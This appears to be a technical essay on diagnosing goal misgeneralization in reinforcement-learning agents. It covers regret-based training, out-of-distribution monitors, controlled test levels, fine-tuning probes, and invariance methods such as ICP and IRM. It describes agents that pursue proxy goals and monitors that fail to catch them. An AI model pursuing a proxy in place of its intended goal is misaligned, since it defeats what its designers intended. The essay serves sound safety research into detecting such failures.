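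### Finding such levels when the proxy is unknown

All this assumes that somebody has guessed the proxy. If nobody has, a program can search for levels in which the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best achievable return:

```
regret(π, θ)  =  best V_R(θ) − V_R(π, θ)
```

In the corner maze, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best return is about 0.99. A mouse that sits in the corner until time runs out gets nothing, so its regret is about 0.99. If walls surround the cheese, the best return is zero and so is the regret. Searching for low reward rather than high regret would turn up these impossible levels first. When the researchers trained agents against an adversary that minimises reward, the agents did not perform capably in any level.

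Mild preferences barely affect regret. A mouse that takes twenty extra steps to visit the corner before fetching the cheese has a regret of only about 0.02.

Two theorems describe what happens if training uses such a search and what can happen if it does not. Both concern a shift in which the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximises average reward on a fixed mix of levels and stops within a small distance ε of the best possible average. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

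```
Theorem 1.  If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with
   V_R(π, training)    ≥  best V_R(training) − ε
   V_P(π, deployment)  =  best V_P(deployment)
   V_R(π, deployment)  <  best V_R(deployment) − βC
```

If distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy can look fully trained, pursue the proxy perfectly after the shift, and do badly at the intended task. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training and 90 per cent of deployment, and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 before the shift and more than 0.45 after it. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds that policy or a better one depends on the network and the algorithm, which the theorem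 does not cover.

The second theorem covers minimax expected regret. Under this objective, an adversary picks the mix of levels where the current policy has the highest regret, and training minimizes that worst-case regret.

```
Theorem 2.  If the worst-case regret of π is within ε of the
            lowest achievable, then
   V_R(π, deployment)  ≥  best V_R(deployment) − ε
```

The adversary could have picked the deployment mix of levels, so regret in deployment cannot exceed the worst case. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The guarantee therefore covers any deployment mix drawn from the same space of levels. It weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because some regret is then unavoidable and the bound needs an extra term. It also depends on the reward being correct in the rare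 levels, which designers have thought about least.

The experiments compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL also edits stored levels at random, by adding a wall or moving the mouse's start, and keeps the results that score high. Both methods need to know the best achievable return. In one version a graph algorithm calculated it exactly; in the other the program used the highest return the agent had ever obtained in that level. With 1 per cent of distinguishing levels in training, the results were:

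| World | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Pursues the corner | Pursues the cheese with every method |
| Cheese on a dish | Pursues the cheese | Pursues the cheese |
| Keys and chests | Collects too many keys | ACCEL succeeds with exact regret, but with estimated regret does worse than ordinary training |

With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Each of the weaker combinations also failed below some threshold, and in the corner maze some otherwise sound agents still missed the cheese in certain places.

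The keys and chests failure matters most for diagnosis. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely opens them quickly by luck, so its best past return stays low and its regret appears small. The failure of an agent that always pursues the proxy would also be missed, because its best return is no better than its latest one and the estimated regret is therefore zero. A second agent, trained on more varied levels, would give a more accurate estimate of the achievable return.

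The search also depends on which parts of a level it can change. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, so when training included no distinguishing levels, it had none to copy. A variant that could place the cheese anywhere filled its store with distinguishing levels even when training included none. Someone still had to decide that the cheese's position was worth varying, which is a large part of guessing the proxy.

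One can also run the same search against a frozen agent to find test levels. The search will return both capability failures and goal failures, because a pit the agent cannot jump produces as much regret as cheese it ignores. To tell them apart, one has to look at what the agent does in those levels. If it keeps travelling smoothly to the same kind of place, that place is a candidate goal.

### Why an alarm for unfamiliar inputs is not enough

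The search would be less necessary if a monitor could detect whenever the agent met something new. Existing detectors do well on some shifts. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a standard detector based on distance from familiar data scored between 0.83 and 0.91 when the tests broke a correlation or rescaled the environment's dynamics. Moving a small yellow coin to a new place is a subtler change than either of these.

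Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used signals to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask for help. The helper, a second agent trained on levels with displaced coins, chose the action for one step at a time. Five of the signals came from the first agent's action probabilities, and one of these triggered a request whenever the most likely action fell below a set probability. Two more came from an anomaly detector, applied to the screen for one and to the agent's internal features for the other. They ran every method on 1,000 levels.

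All the methods beat the agent working alone, but asking equally often at random moments clearly beat the action-based signals and roughly tied with the anomaly detector. The action-based signals did worse because they mostly fired at the far wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin. That would be evidence that the agent had a false belief rather than a wrong goal, but I would not give it much weight.

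Training runs ended at the coin, so the agent had never seen the end of a level without one, and the unfamiliar image alone could change its action probabilities.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the helper, once called, keeps control for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. One used the signal based on the most likely action, and the other asked for help with a fixed probability *q* at every step, whatever was on the screen. The second method is in effect a rule about time spent on the level, since the chance of having asked by step *t* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*, which reaches 63 per cent by step 100 when *q* = 0.01. The more sophisticated detectors, including one based on disagreement among several networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

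The action-based signal probably improved because a helper who takes over permanently at the wall can go back for the coin, which a helper who controls a single step cannot do. Plaut also points out that the timing rule works because reaching the wall without the coin does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help after a long delay would often come too late.

Results are a little better for language models. Research listed by MATS, a fellowship programme, raised the share of cases caught from 39 to 45 per cent by combining such detectors with a guard model, which flags unsafe behaviour. But even a perfect detector would not distinguish capability failures from goal failures, because inputs are unfamiliar in both.

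### Changing the cue and the difficulty separately

A real shift often changes several things at once. Suppose a CoinRun agent fails on new levels that have both displaced coins and wider pits. Testing it on levels with only one of these changes helps separate their effects. The table shows the expected results under each verdict, where "lost skill" means that the agent cannot cope with the wider pits.

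| | Familiar pits | Wider pits |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin at the wall** | Every verdict: gets the coin | Lost skill or mixture: falls short. Wrong goal or false belief: gets the coin |
| **Coin on a side branch** | Lost skill: gets the coin. Wrong goal, false belief or mixture: runs to the wall | Lost skill or mixture: falls short. Wrong goal or false belief: runs to the wall |

The original failure is in the bottom right cell, where a lost skill and a mixture look the same, but the bottom left cell distinguishes them. A wrong goal and a false belief produce the same results in every cell, so this design cannot tell them apart, however many levels one runs.

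Results need three categories: the agent reached the coin, reached the wall, or reached neither. A plain success rate would combine the last two, which the test is meant to tell apart.

An agent sometimes succeeds in three cells and fails only in the fourth. For example, it might fetch a displaced coin when the pits are familiar but run to the wall when they are wider. A fixed preference for the wall would not produce this pattern. The side branch may be too risky with wide pits, or the agent may have trouble picking out the coin in a busier scene and fall back on the wall. In either case, the next step is to test the skill involved.

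The two changes must also be kept separate. Lowering the image contrast is a poor way to raise the difficulty because it makes the coin harder to see as well as the pits. Widening the pits raises the difficulty without changing how the coin looks. Cues can also differ in strength. In the cheese-on-a-dish world, the researchers encoded the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once, to encourage a policy based on the dish. Changing an object's visibility may also change which goal the agent follows.

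*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides the left-hand column of this design for its own agents by checking that they earned high reward on non-distinguishing levels, in addition to scoring them on both goals. The four cells are also four environments in the causal sense, each with a known mechanism changed, so invariance methods can reuse the data.

### Checking the skill without the conflict

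Fetching a displaced coin may take skills that running to the wall never needed. The test therefore needs a control level that requires the same skills, but where an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the wall would behave the same way.

- If the coin sits on a high ledge, build a level with an equally high ledge on the only route to the wall, and put the coin at the wall.
- If fetching the coin means turning back, build a level whose only route to the wall doubles back to the left. An agent trained to run right may never have learned to do this.
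- If the agent may not be able to see the coin, first check that the coin survives in the image the agent receives. Then offer two equally long corridors that end in identical walls, with the coin in one of them.

If an agent clears the ledge in the control but ignores the coin on the ledge, it was able to make the jump. If it fails the control, its goal remains unclear. In the corridor test, an agent that reliably picks the corridor with the coin can see the coin. If the agent picks at random, the test can't show whether it fails to see the coin or is indifferent to it.

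Control levels can also be unfamiliar to the agent. In the keys and chests world, agents trained only on levels with plenty of keys did poorly when keys were scarce. A failed control is therefore worth repeating on levels closer to those used in training.

It also helps to run a reference agent trained on distinguishing levels, where the goals conflict. Some of the randomly generated mazes have no solution, so the researchers used the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest score they could expect. If the reference agent also fails on a test level, the level is probably too hard to reveal any agent's goal.

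### Tuning a copy

Controls test skills one by one, so they can miss an agent that has every skill a task needs but can't combine them. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability suggests a direct test, which is to train a copy of the agent briefly on the intended task in the new conditions and compare it with a fresh network trained on the same levels.

Shah's team give no figure for "quick". Suppose the copy fetches 90 per cent of displaced coins after 2 million steps and the fresh network needs 100 million. That ratio of 2 per cent is weak evidence of an existing skill, because the fresh network had to learn to see, jump and dodge from nothing, and nearly any trained agent would beat it. A stricter test uses an agent with a similar background that certainly lacks the skill, such as one trained only on levels without ledges. If the suspect agent learns to fetch coins from ledges much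 faster than that one, it probably had the skill already. The tester should fix the target score and the training budget beforehand, since almost any agent will learn the task eventually.

Tuning may, however, teach the skill instead of revealing it. An agent that can already jump over pits might need very little practice to jump onto a ledge, so fast learning would show only that it nearly had the skill. One way to address this is to leave the disputed skill out of the tuning, by tuning the copy on displaced coins at ground level and then testing it on coins on ledges. If it fetches them, the tuning cannot have taught it to jump onto ledges, because the tuning included none. If it does not, the result is ambiguous, since the copy may have learned only to pick up coins on the ground.

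This does not answer the objection when the disputed skill is detecting the coin, because any tuning that rewards coins will also teach the agent to detect them. There is some evidence that CoinRun agents do lack this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the altered levels to control when the agent hands over to its helper. The program that took the screen as input handed over 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that took only the agent's internal features as input handed over 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

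The evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges may have been an easier strategy to learn. It also fits poorly with Langosco's experiment, in which visible coins had a small influence on the agent. But if the conclusion is right, the standard example of a goal failure also involves a missing perceptual skill, and quick tuning would show that the repair takes little training, but not that the agent already had the skill.

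Slow tuning is also hard to interpret. An agent that runs confidently to the wall seldom finds a coin placed elsewhere, so it gets little reward to learn from. A fresh network that moves at random may get more. Giving the copy some successful runs to imitate removes that handicap. An old goal can also interfere with learning a new one, as Brown and Young found when successive goals shared a feature. The copy may then learn slowly because its proxy is well entrenched, even though all its skills are intact.

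Their agents also kept old preferences after a full second training stage of 3 million steps. A copy that has learned to fetch the coin may still prefer the wall whenever the coin is a little out of the way. Success after tuning is therefore evidence about what the agent could do, and anyone hoping to deploy the tuned copy has to rerun the distinguishing levels.

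## How invariance methods look for causes across environments

The tests described so far rely on the tester knowing what they changed, such as the coin's position or the width of the pits. Invariance methods also work on data from several environments when nobody knows exactly what changed between them. Statisticians developed these methods for a problem that doesn't involve agents, which is finding the direct causes of one quantity, called the target, among the other measured quantities.

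The principle behind them takes one step. Suppose that the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the target. The target's own mechanism is then the same everywhere:

```
in every environment:   target = g(direct causes, noise)
```

The function g and the noise distribution do not change, so the target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. Its relation to other variables, such as its effects or by-products of a shared cause, may shift. Its relation to an incomplete set of its direct causes may also shift, because an intervention can change how the missing causes vary with the included ones.

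Economists discussed this stability in the 1940s under the name "autonomy". *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses it to infer causes. The method looks for every set of variables whose relation to the target stays the same across environments, because the set of direct causes must be one of them. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues more broadly that invariance is a better mark of truth than probability, since a falsehood repeated often enough in the training data becomes probable. The methods below rely only on the narrower idea that invariance can help identify causes.

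### Rain, a river and a gauge

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of what changes across environments and what stays the same. It has three variables, which one can think of as rainfall (X1), the height of a river (Y) and the reading on a gauge in the river (X2), each measured as a difference from its average. The task is to predict the river's height.

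```
X1  :=  random, with variance s
Y   :=  X1 + noise with variance s
X2  :=  Y + noise with variance 1
```

Rain causes height, and height causes the reading. The environments differ in s, which sets how much the rain varies and also how much the height varies for reasons other than rain. The paper uses values of 10 and 20, but 1 and 4 make the arithmetic easier to follow. Linear regression finds the weights that give the smallest average squared error, and in each environment it gives these:

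| Predict Y from | Weights, s = 1 | Weights, s = 4 | Squared error, s = 1 | Squared error, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the first row has the same weight in both environments. The weight on the gauge alone is s / (s + ½), which depends on s. With both variables, the regression in effect combines two imperfect readings of the height, the rain with error variance s and the gauge with error variance 1. The best combination gives the rain a weight of 1/(s + 1) and the gauge a weight of s/(s + 1). As s grows, the rain becomes a less accurate reading and the gauge gets more of the weight.

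Ordinary training goes wrong here because rain, the only cause of the height in the list, is the worst predictor in both environments, as the error columns show. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, minimizes the average error over the pooled data. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it puts a weight of 0.29 on the rain and 0.71 on the gauge. If the gauge then deteriorates so that its noise has a variance of 100, the pooled rule's squared error at s = 4 rises from 0.84 to about 51, while the error of the rule that uses only rain stays at 4.

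Minimising the error in the worst training environment instead of the average error would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to weighting the environments differently, and every weighting of these two environments gives the gauge a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.8.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), works through the sets of candidate variables one at a time.

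1. Take a set of variables, starting with the empty set, and fit a regression that predicts the target from them.
2. Test whether the weights and the leftover errors are the same in every environment, apart from chance. Reject the set if they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.
3. Repeat for every other set, and keep the ones that pass.
4. Return only the variables that belong to every set that passed.

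A quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment.

ICP cannot handle the river example as it stands. The height's own noise changes with s, so the leftover errors differ even for rain, with a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Given enough data, the test would reject all four sets. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the example partly to make this point. For ICP to work, the noise in the height has to stay fixed, say at a variance of 1, while only the variance of the rain changes from 1 to 4. The results are then:

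| Set | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Variance of leftover errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2, then 5 | Rejected |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in both | Kept |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67, then 0.83 | Rejected |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 in both | Kept |

The last set passes even though the gauge causes nothing, because nobody interfered with the gauge and it remained just as useful alongside rain as before. This is why ICP's final step takes the intersection of the passing sets. Rain is in both and the gauge is in only one, so ICP returns only rain.

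The guarantee is short enough to prove here. Suppose that each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5 per cent of the time. The set of true direct causes is invariant, so it passes its own test with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Whenever it passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection therefore cannot contain anything from outside it. In general, for a test with error rate α:

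```
P(every variable returned is a direct cause)  ≥  1 − α
```

The guarantee holds no matter how many other sets ICP tried or how those tests came out. It limits false claims of causation but does not ensure that ICP will find any particular cause.

ICP may return no causes. Suppose only the gauge's noise changes between environments. The test correctly rejects both sets that contain the gauge, but the height's distribution stays the same, so the empty set passes and the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. ICP also returns no causes when the data come from a single environment, or from environments too similar for the test to detect a difference.

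ICP can also return an empty set when two variables move together, as the coin and the wall do in CoinRun's training levels. A set containing either one may pass, and then the intersection contains neither. The result is also empty when no set passes, which usually means that an assumption has failed, for example because something interfered with the target itself. ICP users should check which of these happened, because they need more varied data if the environments were too similar and a different model if every set failed.

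Adding environments that leave the target's mechanism unchanged never shrinks the set of causes that ICP can identify in principle. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, separate interventions that shift the average of each variable other than the target are enough to identify all the direct causes. In some graphs, a single intervention on the direct cause that comes last in the causal order is almost always enough. The analyst does not need to know which variables the interventions affected.

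One can also make environments by splitting ordinary records, as long as the split does not depend on the target or its effects. Peters and colleagues did this with data on 4,739 American school pupils to find what causes someone to complete a university degree. They put the pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college in one environment and the rest in the other. Of the 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had effects clearly different from zero. Splitting the pupils by their later income would not have been legitimate, because income is partly an effect of the degree.

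A test on yeast genes is better evidence than the school data, where nobody knows the true causes. Peters and colleagues had activity measurements for 6,170 genes, from 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal samples and the altered strains as two environments, and set aside the strain needed to check each proposed cause. ICP produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time, and none of the rival methods got more than two of its top eight right.

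Eight pairs is a small number, and the result depended on a strict rule for discarding models that fitted badly. With a looser rule, 9 of 21 pairs were correct. In simulations, where the assumptions held, ICP's rate of false claims stayed within the guaranteed limit of 5 per cent, while every rival method's rate exceeded 40 per cent in some settings. But ICP often missed causes. It was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 simulated settings, while one competing method was best in 54.

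The number of sets doubles with every additional variable. Twenty variables give about a million sets, so for the yeast data a less computationally demanding method first selected ten candidate genes for each target, and ICP then tested sets of at most three genes.

### Invariant risk minimization

For an agent that plays from the screen, finding the candidate causes is a harder problem than the number of sets. The agent's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. The coin is a pattern across many pixels, so a method has to find that pattern before it can test whether the pattern is a cause.

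Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn the features and test their stability at the same time. "Risk" here just means average error. The objective has two levels:

```
choose Φ and w to minimise    Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to, for every training environment e:
     w  minimises  R_e(w′ ∘ Φ)  over all possible w′
```

The symbols have these roles:

- e is a training environment, and R_e is the average error in it.
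- Φ turns the raw input, such as an image, into features.
- w turns the features into a prediction, and w ∘ Φ means doing first Φ and then w.
- w′ stands for any alternative to w that uses the same features.

The upper level selects for accurate predictions. The lower level allows only features for which the same w is best in every environment. In the original river example, if Φ keeps only rain, the best w is a weight of 1 in both environments, so this Φ is allowed. If Φ keeps rain and gauge, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in one environment and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, so this Φ is ruled out. A Φ that discards all the features is also allowed, because no w can then improve the predictions, but it predicts too badly to be chosen at the upper level. Unlike ICP, IRM does not require the noise in the height to stay constant, because extra noise leaves the best weight on rain unchanged.

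Solving this exactly is impractical. Every time training adjusts Φ, it would have to find the best w again in each environment. The version people actually use, IRMv1, replaces the lower level with a penalty:

```
minimise over Φ:

   Σ_e [ R_e(Φ)  +  λ · ‖ slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1 ‖² ]
```

Now Φ produces the whole prediction, and w is a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes w as a dummy, which training never adjusts. It is used only to test whether scaling every prediction up or down slightly would reduce the error in each environment. If the slope of the error with respect to w is zero at w = 1, scaling would not help, and w = 1 is already the best choice for that environment. If the slope is far from zero, a different w would fit that environment better, and the penalty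 grows. The number λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy. At λ = 0 only the error terms are left, which is ERM when the environments contribute equal amounts of data.

Doubling w and halving Φ gives the same predictions, so one can fix w at a convenient value and adjust only Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, w can be a single number.

The river example shows how the penalty works. The pooled rule, 0.29 for rain and 0.71 for the gauge, has a slope of +0.61 at s = 1 and −0.61 at s = 4. In the first environment its predictions are too large and in the second they are too small. ERM adds the two together, and they cancel. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding, so the disagreement counts:

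| Rule | Total error | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, mostly gauge | 1.43 | 0.75 × λ |
| Rain only | 5 | 0 |
| Always predict the average | 10 | 0 |

Solving the equations shows that the last two rules are the only linear ones with no penalty in either environment. As λ grows, the best solution therefore approaches the rain-only rule. With a small λ, the pooled rule, which uses the gauge, would still be chosen, since at λ = 1 it has the lower score, 2.18 against 5. The result depends on λ, and the formula gives no guidance on how large λ should be.

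Two environments are enough here because there are only two inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues have a general theorem for linear models, but the number of environments it requires grows with the number of inputs, so it would require far too many for images. They have no such theorem for non-linear networks, so their case for using IRM on images rests on experiments.

### Coloured digits

The best-known experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and has the same structure as the river example. The shape of the digit corresponds to the rain, the label to the height, and a colour to the gauge.

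Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Predictions based on the digit alone can therefore be right only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but in only 10 per cent of the test images.

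In training, colour is thus a better guide than shape. It is right 85 per cent of the time on average, and combining it with shape cannot improve on that, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. Colour can still be recognised as the spurious feature because its reliability changes between environments. The odds that it is right are 4 to 1 in one training environment and 9 to 1 in the other, so the ideal classifier would give it a different weight in each. For shape, the odds are 3 to 1 in both.

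The team trained small neural networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs:

| Training | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

The network trained on grey images is the reference because its inputs contain no colour. On the test images, IRM came within about six points of that network's accuracy, although no one had specified that colour was the problem. ERM scored far below chance. Its training accuracy is above the 85 per cent that colour and shape can provide, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels as well. Someone who compared the two methods on the training data alone would have chosen ERM, which scored more than 16 points higher there.

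The experiment is very favourable to IRM because it has a single, obvious spurious feature whose reliability differs between the environments by design. Grunenwald and colleagues ran a recent test on text. They planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film plots in three causally different ways, making nine set-ups. In most of them, the cue agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and never in the test data. IRM beat ERM on the test data in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the comparison covers choosing among existing features and not learning new ones.

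### Risk extrapolation

The main variant of IRM drops the question about w and compares the errors themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a penalty called V-REx, which adds the variance of the errors across the m training environments to their sum:

```
minimise    β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)  +  Σ_e R_e
```

β plays the same role as λ in IRMv1. On the coloured digits, a rule based on colour is wrong 20 per cent of the time in one training environment and 10 per cent in the other, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25 per cent of the time in both. A large β therefore favours the shape rule, even though that rule makes more mistakes.

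V-REx scored 68.7 per cent on the coloured test digits, about the same as IRM. According to the paper, some scores in that comparison came from tuning on the test set. On a benchmark where settings were chosen using only the training environments, V-REx, IRM and ERM all scored about 52 per cent. V-REx has a clearer advantage when the environments also differ in how common each kind of input is, for instance when low digits are rare in one of them. It beat IRM in all three such variants of the task, and trying hundreds of random settings for each method did not change the order.

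V-REx can fail when noise differs between environments. In the original river example, the rain-only rule has errors of 1 and 4, so V-REx penalises it heavily. The only linear rule with equal errors in both environments predicts that the height equals the gauge reading, with an error of 1 in each. With a large β, V-REx would therefore select the gauge, which is the variable IRM is meant to discard.

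### Causes of the target

ICP returns a list of variables and an upper bound on the probability that the list includes a variable that is not a cause. IRM and V-REx return a trained predictor with no such bound, and someone still has to find out which features the predictor uses.

Those features need not be causes, either. In Grunenwald and colleagues' film plots, the genre shapes the words of the description, so the words are effects of the label. IRM still found a stable relation because the genres were equally common in every environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* likewise distinguishes good prediction under new conditions from causal inference, since a relation can be invariant across the available environments without being causal. Calling an invariant feature a cause therefore also requires the assumptions about which variables the interventions acted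 on.

When those assumptions hold, the result is a claim about what causes the chosen target. In CoinRun, reaching the coin causes the reward. Data with displaced coins should lead to the same answer whether the agent that produced the data pursues the coin or heads for the wall and sometimes bumps into a coin on the way.

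## When invariance methods pick the wrong features

A tester might run an invariance method on records of an agent's choices to learn which feature the agent follows. The method may return a feature that merely accompanies that one, in which case the tester mistakes a proxy for the agent's goal. Or it may find no stable feature, and the tester misses a goal the agent does have. Researchers have found several faults in IRM that lead to one error or the other, and have proposed repairs for most of these faults.

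### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a simple linear model where each feature is an average that depends on the target, plus normally distributed noise. They showed that IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features in this model. Otherwise, some mixture of the spurious features looks invariant.

Suppose an agent at a fork goes right (+1) or left (−1), following the coin but making some mistakes. The light and the crates also tend to be on the side it chooses. The table gives the average of each signal when the agent goes right. These averages change sign when it goes left, and each signal has noise with a variance of 1.

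| | Coin | Light | Crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch of levels | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second batch | 1 | 1 | 3 |

IRM rules out light alone because its best weight is 6 in the first batch and 2 in the second, and it rules out crates alone for the same reason. But the sum of light and crates averages 4 in both batches and has a best weight of 4 in both, so IRM allows a rule that combines the coin with this sum. This rule also has lower error than the coin alone, since it is right 99.9 per cent of the time in both batches, against 84 per cent for the coin. In a new batch where light and crates both average −1, the combined rule is right only 16 per cent of the time, while the coin is still right 84 per cent. A tester who trusted IRM's result would report that the agent steers mainly by light and crates.

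A third batch with averages of 2 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its average would drop from 4 to 3. This would not happen if the third batch had averages of 2 and 2, since the sum would still average 4. Adding environments therefore fixes the problem only if they differ in the right ways, and images would again need far too many. ICP avoids the problem in this example because it tests the variables as measured and never adds them together.

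The problem is worse for deep networks, because even a large number of training environments may not help. Rosenfeld and his co-authors construct a predictor that uses only the true features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like an ERM predictor everywhere else. This predictor incurs almost no IRM penalty. With 1,000 spurious features, one version of it differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training input in 30 trillion. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it matches ERM on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than nine times in ten.

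This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues are still pessimistic about IRM, because ERM should do about as well if the training environments cover the space of possible environments well enough to rule out such predictors. They extend all of these results to the main alternatives to IRM, including V-REx.

### Recognising the environment instead of the cause

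A network can satisfy the penalty more simply by learning features whose values never overlap between environments. IRM compares what a feature value predicts in one environment with what the same value predicts in another, so it has nothing to compare if no value occurs in both.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of the coloured digits to test this. One class makes up 90 per cent of the first training environment and 10 per cent of the second, and the colours largely reveal which environment an image comes from. A network that infers the environment from colour can predict the more common class and be right 90 per cent of the time, whereas predicting from shape is right only 75 per cent of the time. The colour-based predictions are well calibrated within each environment, so the penalty is close to zero.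 In the test environment the classes are equally common, so this method no longer works. IRM's accuracy fell sharply once the link between colour, environment and class became stronger than the link between shape and class.

The same thing could easily happen in a diagnosis. Suppose an agent goes right in 90 per cent of the levels in one batch and left in 90 per cent of the levels in another, and the two batches have different background art. The method may return the background as the feature the agent follows. Guo and colleagues add a second penalty that makes the features of each class overlap across environments, which improved accuracy considerably on their dataset. Balancing the classes within each environment did not solve the problem. It also helps if the tester gives every batch the same background art.

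### A penalty that checks too little

The faults so far come from IRM's objective or from the choice of environments. IRMv1, the practical version, has an additional fault of its own. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) demonstrate it in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with two input bits that represent a digit's shape and colour.

The target is +1 or −1. The shape bit is a copy of the target with a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. The colour bit is also a copy of the target, but its chance of being flipped is 20 per cent in one training environment, 25 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment. The table shows how strongly each method predicts the class that the shape indicates, where 1 is certainty, and the resulting loss (half the squared error).

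| Method | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Loss in training | Loss in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM does not use colour, as intended. IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, and raising λ increases that reliance. This happens because IRMv1's penalty only measures whether scaling all the predictions by the same factor would reduce the error. When the bits disagree, IRMv1 predicts 0.29, which is too low in both training environments, where the correct predictions are 0.38 and 0.50. When they agree, it predicts 0.96, which is slightly too high in both. The two mistakes cancel, so no single scaling factor helps and the penalty is zero. Full IRM can correct each prediction separately, so it detects both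 mistakes. Adding more training environments does not help as long as colour is flipped less than 28 per cent of the time in each.

The damage in this example is limited because all three rules still choose the class that the shape indicates and differ only in confidence. The fault also requires a shape bit that is right more than about 85 per cent of the time, so it does not appear in the original coloured digits, where shape is right 75 per cent of the time. When Kamath's team trained real networks on a coloured-digit version of the failing case, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, but no worse. A tester who read the weights as a list of what an agent cares about would still greatly overestimate the importance of colour.

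Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the fault to an indirect comparison. IRMv1 checks each environment against a quantity that itself changes between environments. Their replacement, MRI-v1, compares the environments directly, by requiring the average of prediction times target to be the same in all of them. This works in the two-bit example. Let *a* be the prediction when the bits agree, *b* the prediction when they disagree, and β the chance that colour is flipped:

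```
average of prediction × target  =  a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)
```

This stays the same as β changes only if *a* = *b*, which means ignoring colour. Huh and Baidya also report nearly optimal results on image problems.

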